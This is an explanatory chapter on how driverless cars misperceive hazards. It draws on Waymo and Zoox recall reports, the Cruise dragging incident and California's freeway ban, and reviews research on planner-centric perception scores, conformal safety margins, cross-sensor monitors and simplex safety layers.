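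According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one remote operator described seeing the woman thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview these operators to confirm their accounts. If the accounts are accurate, the operators had information that might have helped, but the car moved before they could act on it.

A more general rule would keep an object in the description until the sensors find it somewhere else or confirm that its last detected location is empty. If a person disappears in front of the car during a collision, neither condition holds, because the sensors may not cover the space under the car. The car would have to stay still until someone checked there.

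A stationary car can block traffic or an ambulance. But suppose that dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the road. Moving is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000, and the chance is far higher than that just after a person has disappeared in front of the bumper.

A reinforcement learning agent could learn to wait after a collision, but only if its training episodes continue past the first impact. The simulator would also have to let people disappear from the agent's input while they are still under the car, and penalise the agent for moving in that situation.

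## Robotaxi recalls over floods, smoke, closed lanes and police signals

Driverless taxis have also had trouble with a utility pole, chains, deep water, smoke and a police officer directing traffic. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. These short recall reports contain the companies' own accounts of what their software did.

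A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, and the cars often stay in service. Some companies finish the update before they file the recall report. The table lists ten recalls by Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. Each recall covers every car with the affected software, so the rise in the size of Waymo's recalls from 444 to 4,488 vehicles mostly reflects the growth of its fleet.

| Recall | Vehicles | Hazard | Reported incidents | Fix |
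|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Pickup on tow at an angle | 2 collisions | Software |
| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | Utility pole | 1 collision | Software and map |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Gates and chains | 16 collisions | Software |
| Zoox, May 2025 | 270 | Person lying beside the car | 1 | Software |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school bus | 12 citations | Software |
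| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded road | 1 | Temporary limits on where and when cars drive |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zone | 13 entries | Software and operational changes |
| Zoox, July 2026 | 105 | Heavy smoke | 1 | Software |
| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lane | 11 | None yet; no freeway rides |
| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | Officer's hand signals | 1 collision | Software |

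Waymo said in December 2025 that it uses reinforcement learning and that its driving system passes both a list of objects and learned features to its later stages. Learned features are unlabelled numbers, like the contents of a slot, so they could carry information about smoke or water that no bounding box contains. The recall reports do not attribute any fault to the objects, the learned features or reinforcement learning.

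The recall reports generally contain little information about causes. The form has a space for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank in all six of its reports from February 2024 to July 2026. Zoox filled it in for its 2025 recall but not for the one in 2026. Most of what follows about causes therefore comes from the companies' defect descriptions and timelines.

### A pole, some chains and a fallen rider

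On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only if four things were true:

1. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
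3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

The car had detected the pole but assigned it too low a damage score. Waymo does not define this score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Without one, a car would brake for every plastic bag. But if a pole gets the same low score as a bag, the score gives the planner no basis for treating them differently.

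The conditions also suggest why testing might not reveal the fault. A blog post, *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), notes that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. The pole was in its path only because the car was pulling over. The post also asks how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing, which Waymo's report does not address.

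Waymo changed the software's response to poles and added the missing road edges to its map. The map can keep a car away from a pole even when the damage score is wrong, but only if the pole is permanent and the map is correct.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with gates and chains between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had cited seven, and Waymo told the agency about the other nine. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, without separating the two. Chains are hard to detect because they are thin, so most of what a sensor measures around one is the clear road behind it.

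Waymo says it was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. The company began releasing the final update that November and says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. The last collision happened on 11 December, while the update was still reaching the fleet, and Waymo does not say which version that car was using.

Zoox's 2025 recall involved a failure similar to the one in the Cruise crash, in which a robotaxi lost track of a woman underneath it. In San Francisco on 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that, at less than 0.5 metres per second, the car might not detect a person lying in certain places immediately beside it.

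Zoox says the risk does not occur at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff. The company suspended all driverless operations after the incident and installed new software 13 days later.

### Wrong predictions about a truck and a school bus

Two other recalls addressed faults in predicting what a vehicle would do. In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup from behind, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Neither collision caused injuries. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the pickup did not follow directly behind the tow truck.

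Waymo called this arrangement of vehicles exceptionally rare, and it may be. But cars running the same software share its weaknesses, so one unusual vehicle can cause the same accident each time it encounters one of these cars.

In the school-bus recall, a prediction triggered an inappropriate rule. Waymo's cars had stopped, or were stopping, for school buses with flashing red lights, as the law requires. But the software also had a rule to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars sometimes calculated that they were in the bus's way and drove on to clear its path while children could still have been crossing.

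The rule had been in the software for some time, but it caused this behaviour only after an August 2025 release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Predictions that are better on average can therefore still make the car less safe if a later stage reacts badly to the new errors. Waymo's update stopped the rule from overriding the duty to wait for a school bus. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

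The update may not have solved the wider problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Slowing down for a flood

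On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impossible to cross, slowed down and kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away.

The fault therefore lay after perception. The later stages had a warning about the water, so detecting it more reliably would not have been enough. Waymo describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop on higher-speed roads, and does not explain why the speed of the road mattered. Slowing may have been a compromise, because stopping on a fast road could also cause a crash. That would make sense for a pothole, which does less damage when hit slowly, but deep water can carry away even a slow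 car.

The car may also have lacked estimates of the water's depth and speed, which determine whether it can cross but are hard to measure from the surface. If the system can't tell whether the water is too deep, it has to be able to stop without confirming that it is.

Waymo's temporary remedy, introduced the same day, was to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This relies on Waymo anticipating floods rather than on the car judging the water. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it was working on "additional software safeguards".

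### Cones that close a lane

An object list can give the correct position of every traffic cone without indicating that a lane is closed. If the cones stand 20 metres apart, a car fits through any of the gaps, so a planner that only avoids hitting objects will find a clear path into the closed lane. The whole row of cones and the signs before it mark the closure together. Like the riverbank in *River Raid*, the closure limits where the vehicle can safely go but has no bounding box of its own in the object list.

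On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) also describes six incidents in Phoenix that April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, said his car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance.

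Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone and/or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first fault requires better perception, but a car that recognises the closure and still crosses the cones to get away from merging traffic needs different priorities. In its report, Waymo does not say how many of the 13 entries had each cause.

Waymo's remedy improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. The company also improved how it handles planned closures and made more remote assistance available. It began updating cars on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

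Some of these measures still depend on detecting the zone, so a car that misses a closure completely will not slow down for it. Advance information about planned closures could help in that case, but not when a crew closes a lane at short notice.

### Smoke at a fire scene

Smoke is even harder to describe as an object. It has no clear edge, changes shape, and can hide things an extractor would otherwise detect.

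On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out with guidance from a remote employee. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as a possible failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes.

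There were no cones when the car arrived. After it reversed, firefighters or other responders put out a row of them, blocking two of the three lanes. Later cars then had cones to detect, but a robotaxi will often reach a fire before anyone has had time to place them.

Zoox said it had experienced no other event of this kind. It took extra steps to keep its cars away from fires while it prepared the new software, which it released on 15 July. The report does not describe how the update recognises smoke or how Zoox tested it.

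### An officer behind passing traffic

The hand-signal recall began with a collision on 8 May 2026. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary of Waymo's filing on the car-news site AutoSpies, gives the most detailed public account. An officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer from view. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times also reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before something blocked its view.

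The software could easily represent the officer as an object, but it also had to keep the order to stop in its description after the officer disappeared. That order may have been the car's only warning, because the other vehicle was out of sight. The software needed to retain it until the officer cancelled it or there was good evidence that nobody was directing traffic any more. A short timer would not be enough, since an officer can hold a line of cars for several minutes.

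Waymo started sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. The available accounts do not describe how the new software handles a hidden officer.

### What NHTSA meant by an insufficiency

By July 2026, the regulator had identified a pattern of failures around emergency workers. In a letter to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA (2026) wrote that vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. It called the inability to detect such situations and respond appropriately a "functional insufficiency".

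The letter does not define "functional insufficiency" or cite a standard, but engineers know the term from ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles that covers hazards arising without a malfunction. A car has a functional insufficiency if, for example, its camera works but its software has never learned to recognise smoke. A broken camera is a malfunction, and a different standard, ISO 26262, applies.

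ISO 21448 distinguishes between two kinds of insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification means that the designers did not define the right behaviour for a situation. A performance insufficiency means that the system cannot do what the situation requires, for example because its sensors' range is too short. Either can remain harmless until the car encounters a triggering condition, such as a flooded road.

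Based on the companies' descriptions, the flood recall looks more like a specification problem, because the car detected the water but did not stop. The smoke recall looks more like a performance problem, and the construction-zone recall could involve both. These are interpretations, since neither company uses the standard's categories in its reports.

The term prevents a company from excusing a car that drives into a fire scene with the common defence that every component worked as designed. NHTSA also rejected the argument that such events are too unusual to plan for, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" It said it would meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions and would continue to use its enforcement powers.

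The day before this letter came out, Zoox's safety committee decided to file its smoke recall report, after discussions with NHTSA that had been going on since late June. The report reached the agency eight days after the letter, and The Next Web presents the recall as following the letter.

### California closes its freeways to Waymo

Waymo's June update did not keep its cars out of closed lanes. On 5 November 2026, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which patrol cars deliberately slow the traffic behind them. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

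A traffic break poses much the same problem as a row of cones. The car may detect each patrol vehicle and still calculate that it has room to overtake. Waymo's June software included a better response to emergency vehicles, but the company described it as applying when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and traffic breaks can also happen outside construction zones.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesman called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers present (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The DMV noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents.

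Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued to carry passengers on city streets and to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The company told CBS News that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also called the incidents "largely isolated", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

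Waymo filed its closed-lane recall on 19 November. The report covers eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, again without collisions or injuries. As of 30 November, the ban was still in force, and Rivers reported that Waymo was working on a permanent fix. To return to California's freeways, the company has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

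### Fewer crashes, more closed lanes

Waymo responds to criticism mainly by citing its crash record. Potter reports that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer injury crashes. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) offers some outside support for the trend. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company had also put more cars on the road.

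Raw crash totals are less useful. Waymo cars were involved in 536 (94%) of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November 2026, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). But Waymo also runs by far the largest robotaxi service. Without the distance each company drove, or information about who caused the crashes, the total does not show whether Waymo's cars are more dangerous than other companies'.

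A robotaxi fleet can have a low crash rate and still have a serious weakness around closed lanes. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents involved a collision, so they don't count towards the crash rate. They were also very rare. In May, Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week. At that pace, it would have made about 2.9 million trips between 1 October and 9 November, or roughly 260,000 for each closed-lane incident. Most of those trips probably never came near a closed freeway lane, so this figure is a poor measure of how a car behaves when it meets one.

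Eleven incidents without a collision are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. If each entry had a 10% chance of ending in a collision, there would be a 31% chance of seeing none in 11 (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). Judging the risk would require Waymo to report how many closed lanes its cars encountered, how many they entered, and how close they came to the people working there.

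## Measuring and bounding perception errors before they cause harm

Most of the recalls came after something went wrong on a public road. To address dangerous perception errors earlier, engineers can score each detection error by how much it changes the machine's plan, enlarge every detected object by a precalculated margin, or compare the sensors with each other during the drive. The tests below did not involve reinforcement learning agents, but engineers could build most of these safeguards around a learned policy too, because they work mainly on the object extractor's output.

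### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

Ordinary detection scores count mistakes regardless of their consequences. Recall, for example, is the share of real objects that the detector finds, so missing a pedestrian in front of the vehicle lowers it as much as missing a car in a distant car park.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score called the planning KL-divergence (PKL), which measures how far apart a planner's plans are when it is given the true objects and when it is given the detector's. Their planner is a neural network that predicts where the car will be over the next four seconds by giving a probability to each 0.3-metre-wide square of the surroundings. The researchers trained it on 1.2 million recorded trajectories from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore.

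If P is the plan made with the true objects and Q the plan made with the detected ones, the divergence is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible positions x, and PKL adds up the results for each moment in the plan. Two identical plans score 0. Scores are in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a planner that only chooses between braking and driving on. Suppose it brakes with probability 0.90 when a pedestrian is in its input, and 0.05 when the detector misses her. The miss then scores:

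0.90 × ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.95) ≈ 2.38 nats

| Error | Chance of braking, true objects | Chance of braking, detected objects | Divergence (nats) | Misses counted by recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.38 | 1 |
| Missed parked car | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Phantom pedestrian | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.99 | 0 |

The missed pedestrian scores about 4,500 times as much as the missed parked car, though recall treats them as equal.

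Philion and colleagues found the same kind of difference in real scenes. They deleted five vehicles at a time from the true object lists and compared PKL with the nuScenes detection score, a standard expert-designed measure for driving. The nuScenes score barely changed with the choice of vehicles, while PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were close or moving fast. They also showed people pairs of error patterns on which the two scores disagreed and asked which was more dangerous. Of 730 responses covering 75 scenes, 79% agreed with PKL. Some comments suggested that people had misunderstood the task, and the survey measured how dangerous an error looked, not whether it would cause a crash.

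One weakness of PKL, shown in the third row of the table, is that it measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm results. A phantom that makes the car brake therefore scores nearly as high as a miss that makes it hit someone. When the researchers ranked a leading detector's mistakes by PKL, the worst was a phantom directly in front of the car. An engineer choosing between two detectors would still have to check which kind of error produced each score.

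### When the planner hides the error

A planner that wrongly ignores an object also hides the detector's failure to find it. If the planner brakes with probability 0.05 whether or not the pedestrian is in its input, P and Q are identical, and failing to detect her scores 0. A detector that never found the ball would look almost perfect by this measure if it were paired with the *Pong* agents that largely ignored the ball.

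*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) recommends verifying the planner before using it to judge perception, and comparing scores only when they come from the same planner. Philion and colleagues describe their planner as only good enough for the purpose. The position it predicted as most likely for the car was, on average, 1.27 metres from the real one. They also acknowledge that it gives little weight to people on the pavement, whom a robotaxi must detect to pick them up.

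PKL also fails to count missed objects that nobody labelled, because its "true" list contains only what people marked in the recordings. If both they and the detector missed the fallen branch, it is absent from both runs of the planner, and the miss does not lower the detector's score.

*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that the formula also needs a planner with some randomness. If a planner always picks a single action, the divergence is zero when the two actions match and infinite when they differ, so braking slightly late could score as badly as not braking at all. Many reinforcement learning policies avoid this problem because they already assign a probability to every action, and engineers could calculate the divergence directly from these policies without training a separate planner.

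### Newer scores that do not run a planner

Several recent scores don't depend on a planner. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates how much effort it would take to avoid the collision each error could cause. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies simple geometric rules to the bounding boxes and compares the resulting scores with collision rates in a simulator where the car's actions affect what happens next. This comparison is a better test than a survey, because a score can match people's intuitions without predicting crashes.

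*EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together because an error in one can change how dangerous an error in the other is. On a dataset of simulated accidents, it flagged critical errors that precision and recall did not capture. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe misdetections but counts only visible objects. This avoids unfairly penalizing a detector for objects its sensors cannot reach, but the score then omits hazards such as a pedestrian behind a parked van.

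A geometric score does not hide an error just because one planner ignores the object, but it also does not show how a particular policy will react. In *Pong*, misperceiving the opponent's paddle would look harmless to anyone who knows the rules, yet it would ruin the play of an agent that depends on the paddle. For a learned policy, it makes sense to use both geometric and planner-based scores and investigate the cases where they disagree.

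### A margin with a known failure rate

Better scores help engineers choose a detector, but even the best one will sometimes put a box in the wrong place. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to calculate a safety margin for new ones. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, applied it to a four-legged robot that had to cross a room without bumping into chairs. It takes four steps:

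1. Collect calibration scenes that resemble the places where the robot will work, and record where the objects really are.
2. For each scene, find the smallest margin that would make the detected boxes cover every visible object, from every position the robot might occupy.
3. Sort these margins from smallest to largest and pick the one with rank k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where N is the number of scenes and ε the acceptable failure rate.
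4. Enlarge every box by that margin on each side whenever the robot is working.

With 200 scenes and a failure rate of 5%, k is 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, which rounds up to 191, so the margin is the 191st smallest error.

If the new scene comes from the same source as the other 200, its error is equally likely to take any of the 201 places when all the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. The margin is too small only if the new error ranks 192nd or higher. The chance of that is 10 in 201, or 4.98%. Using the 190th smallest error as the margin would raise the chance to 11 in 201, or 5.47%, which is slightly too high. The method's main attraction is that this argument works for any detector and any pattern of errors.

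The 5% is an average over the sets of 200 scenes the engineers might have collected. If they happened to collect mostly easy scenes, their margin will be too small. Dixit and colleagues chose a stricter rank so that the guarantee holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. With 200 scenes, this would mean using the 197th smallest error.

The failure rate also applies to whole scenes, not to single images. At a 5% failure rate, a robot that enters 20 new rooms has a 64% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰), though an error doesn't always cause a collision. That may be acceptable for a slow robot among chairs, but not for a car. A lower failure rate requires many more scenes. The minimum is 19 scenes for a rate of 5% and 9,999 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. Splitting each scene into hundreds of images wouldn't help, because images of the same room tend to contain the same errors.

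### A robot among chairs

Dixit and colleagues calibrated their detector in 400 simulated rooms, each with one to five chairs, and accepted a failure rate of 15%. They took the worst error over 2,000 positions in each room because enlarging the boxes changes the robot's route. The robot then views the chairs from different angles, and the detector may make different mistakes, so a margin calculated only from the old route would lose its guarantee.

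With this precaution, the margin came to 0.75 metres. A second version of the method instead averaged the errors over positions and produced a margin of only 0.05 metres. In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot with the smaller margin treated part of a chair as free space in 54% of rooms and collided in 14%. The robot with the larger margin did neither in any room.

When the researchers changed one setting of the route planner, the robot with the smaller margin made detection errors in 64% of rooms but collided in only 2%. The number of errors poorly predicted the number of collisions. This mismatch is also the reason for scores like PKL.

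The researchers then tested a real robot on 30 arrangements of chairs. With a margin of 0.73 metres, it stayed safe in 90% of the trials, while with the averaged margin it collided in half of them. The 90% meets the promised 85%, but 27 successes out of 30 would not be very surprising even if the true rate were below 80%. The comparison between the two margins is the stronger result.

A wide margin leaves the robot little room to move, shrinking a 1.8-metre gap between chairs to about 0.4 metres. To recover some space, the system keeps a region marked as occupied only if every view so far has marked it, so the enlarged boxes shrink as the robot looks around. In the simulated rooms, the robot reached its goal only slightly less often than with the other methods. But if the detector misses a chair in a single view, the system clears that space and later views cannot restore it. The calibration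 accounts for this by counting a room as a success only if the boxes are right from every position. In the remaining rooms, however, space wrongly cleared after one view stays cleared.

Retraining the detector on similar rooms can reduce the margin, but it uses up rooms that the calibration needs. With 200 rooms for each purpose, the margin fell to 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 rooms for retraining and 100 for calibration, the margin grew to 0.93 metres and the robot reached its goal in 76% of trials.

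### New surroundings and missing boxes

The guarantee depends on the new scenes coming from the same source as the calibration scenes. Suppose the margin fails in 5% of ordinary rooms but always fails in rooms with a glass table, and no calibration room contained one. If a tenth of the rooms in use have a glass table, the failure rate is:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

Nothing in the method would reveal the change. Engineers would have to notice that the surroundings had changed and calibrate again.

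Dixit and colleagues also assume that obstacles stay still. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second crosses the 0.75-metre margin in half a second, about the time between the simulated robot's plan updates. The margin does not correct misclassified objects either. The calibration counts a box that covers a pedestrian as a success even if the box is labelled "vehicle".

Enlarging the boxes helps even less when the detector misses an object completely, because that object has no box to enlarge. The paper does not discuss this case, but its formula implies that if a missed chair stands three metres from the nearest detected one, the margin for that scene has to grow until the detected chair's box covers the missed chair too. Under the same formula, if the detector finds nothing in the room, no margin is large enough and the scene's error is infinite.

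With 200 scenes and a 5% failure rate, the robot's margin is the 191st smallest error. If missed objects make the error infinite in nine or fewer scenes, that margin is finite and usable, and rooms with a missed object count toward the accepted 5%. If they do so in ten or more, the margin is infinite, so the robot would have to treat everything as occupied and could not move. The method can therefore show that a detector misses too many objects, but it cannot locate the missed objects.

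Dixit and colleagues outlined, but did not test, an extension that might help. It uses detectors that estimate how likely each point in space is to be occupied instead of drawing boxes. Engineers could then calibrate the threshold at which a point counts as occupied. A chair with only a 10% estimate would have no box under an ordinary threshold, but a low enough threshold would include it.

Giving the enlarged boxes to a reinforcement learning policy would not be enough to preserve the guarantee, which requires a planner that never enters space marked as occupied. A learned policy may enter that space anyway. The larger boxes would also differ from the policy's training data unless it had been trained with them. A separate filter that rejects unsafe actions would fit the guarantee better.

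### Sensors that check each other

A margin calculated in advance cannot respond to a fault that appears during a drive. A runtime monitor can, if the car has more than one source of information. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, built monitors for Apollo, the open-source driving system. Apollo detects objects separately with a camera, lidar and radar, then combines the results into one list. The monitors compare each pair of these four outputs in the area that both cover, using three tests:

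- Do both contain the same number of objects?
- Are matching objects within 2.5 metres of each other?
- Do matching objects have the same type?

A failed test reveals an error but not its source. If the camera data conflicts with both the lidar and the radar data, the camera is probably wrong. The best monitor combined all 18 tests in a probabilistic model to infer the source of the error.

The monitors were tested in simulated scenes with hazards such as an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. Most methods detected more than 80% of the faulty cases, and over 90% of their alarms were correct. A simple rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed did as well as the complicated methods. Identifying which part had failed was harder. The probabilistic model was right about 85% of the faults it named, but it found only 67% of all faults. It took less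 than 4 milliseconds on average, so speed was not a problem.

In another simulated scene, a deer crossed the road and neither the camera nor the lidar detected it. The radar did, and the monitor raised its first alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.4 metres per second, the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten repeats of the scene with different light and weather, the monitor gave an average warning of 7.54 seconds and raised no false alarms.

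But the alarm stopped as the car got closer, because the deer left the radar's field of view while the camera and lidar still missed it. Both remaining sensors showed a clear road, so every test passed until the radar detected the deer again. A car that cancelled its braking whenever the alarm stopped might speed up towards the deer. The paper suggests a better test, which would account for how unlikely an object is to vanish just because it has left one sensor's view. The same principle applies to the woman under the Cruise robotaxi.

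Antonante and colleagues also calculated the maximum number of simultaneous faults the tests are guaranteed to identify. It is five if a test always fails when either source is wrong, and three if a test may pass when both are wrong, as with the deer. With even less reliable tests it is zero, so the monitor may still be right, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Which alarms are worth stopping for

Perception faults are so common that a car that stopped for every one would barely be usable. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if a fault endangers the car's current plan.

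Suppose the radar reports a car that is missing from the combined list. The monitor takes the scene as the system perceived it and builds an alternative scene that includes the missing car. It then simulates 1,000 possible futures for each and compares the risk. If A is the risk in the perceived scene and B the risk in the alternative, it estimates:

Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

A perception error can be measured by the probability that the plan is dangerous in the alternative scene, given that it looks safe in the perceived one. The threshold for danger, θ, is set so that a chosen share of the perceived futures, such as 99%, falls below it. Missing a car beside the road barely changes the probability, while missing one in the vehicle's own path pushes it towards 1.

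The researchers designed 100 scenarios with perception faults, 24 of which ended in a collision. They compared their monitor with one based on collision probability and another that assumes every driver is trying to crash. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

| Monitor | Collisions predicted (of 24) | False alarms (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the worst of every driver | 23 | 71 |
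| Probability of collision, strictest setting | 22 | 57 |
| Comparison of scenes, 90% threshold | 23 | 19 |
| Comparison of scenes, 95% threshold | 23 | 11 |
| Comparison of scenes, 99% threshold | 22 | 5 |

The most cautious monitor was nearly useless because it raised an alarm in almost every scenario. Comparing the two scenes removed most of the false alarms with little downside. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% avoided six more false alarms but missed one more collision. Which threshold is better depends on what the car does after an alarm. The 95% threshold is clearly better if the car only slows down gently, but if it brakes to a halt, six needless stops are a serious drawback. With the 99% threshold, alarms came 4.7 seconds before the collision on average.

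These results are somewhat optimistic, because the alternative scenes were made by adding a little noise to the objects' true positions. A real monitor would first have to detect the fault and work out what was missing. If it detected 80% of faults and then recognised 92% of the dangerous ones among them, it would catch about 73% of all dangerous faults, assuming the two kinds of failure are independent.

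The scenarios were also far more dangerous than ordinary driving. If only one fault in 1,000 threatened the plan, the best monitor, at the same error rates, would raise about 72 false alarms for every dangerous fault it caught.

### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

Both monitors compare lists of detected objects, so they fail if every list omits the branch. Another approach is to check directly for occupied space. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) argues that to avoid hitting an obstacle, a car needs the distance to it, within a known error, and a line on the road that the car must not cross. It does not need the obstacle's type or full dimensions.

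*Perception Simplex* (2022) turned this idea into a safety layer for Apollo. A simple geometric program groups lidar measurements into obstacles without a neural network. If it finds an obstacle that Apollo has missed and a collision is likely, it overrides Apollo and stops the car. Because the program does not rely on object types, it would detect the fallen branch if the branch were tall enough, and a label that kept changing, as in Tempe, would not affect it.

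The program's simplicity makes it possible to prove when it will work. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the lidar and the program. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres. The program will detect an obstacle half a metre high from 20 metres away. If the car can brake at 6 m/s², it can stop in time from any speed up to √(2 × 6 × 20) ≈ 15 m/s, ignoring delays. For a branch 20 centimetres high, the detection distance falls to 5 metres and the safe speed to about 8 m/s. The program is not guaranteed to detect anything lower than 10 centimetres, however close it is.

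The proof assumes that the lidar works and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. The woman in Tempe was crossing the road, so the proof would not have covered her. The check also cannot tell a utility pole from a plastic bag if both are tall enough, and it offers no protection against deep water or a closed lane between two cones.

*Perception Simplex* stops the car for an obstacle anywhere in its field of view, even in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this needless braking with a safety layer that uses the lane markings detected by the main driving system. The layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. It can also send an obstacle's position to the planner and stop the car only if the planner fails to find a safe route.

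Using the main system's lane markings makes the safety layer less independent. If the markings are wrong, the layer may ignore an obstacle in the car's path. Bansal and colleagues show that the guarantee against a missed obstacle still holds as long as the lane markings are right. If the main system misses an obstacle and the lane markings are also wrong, the risk is between that of the older design and that of a car with no safety layer.

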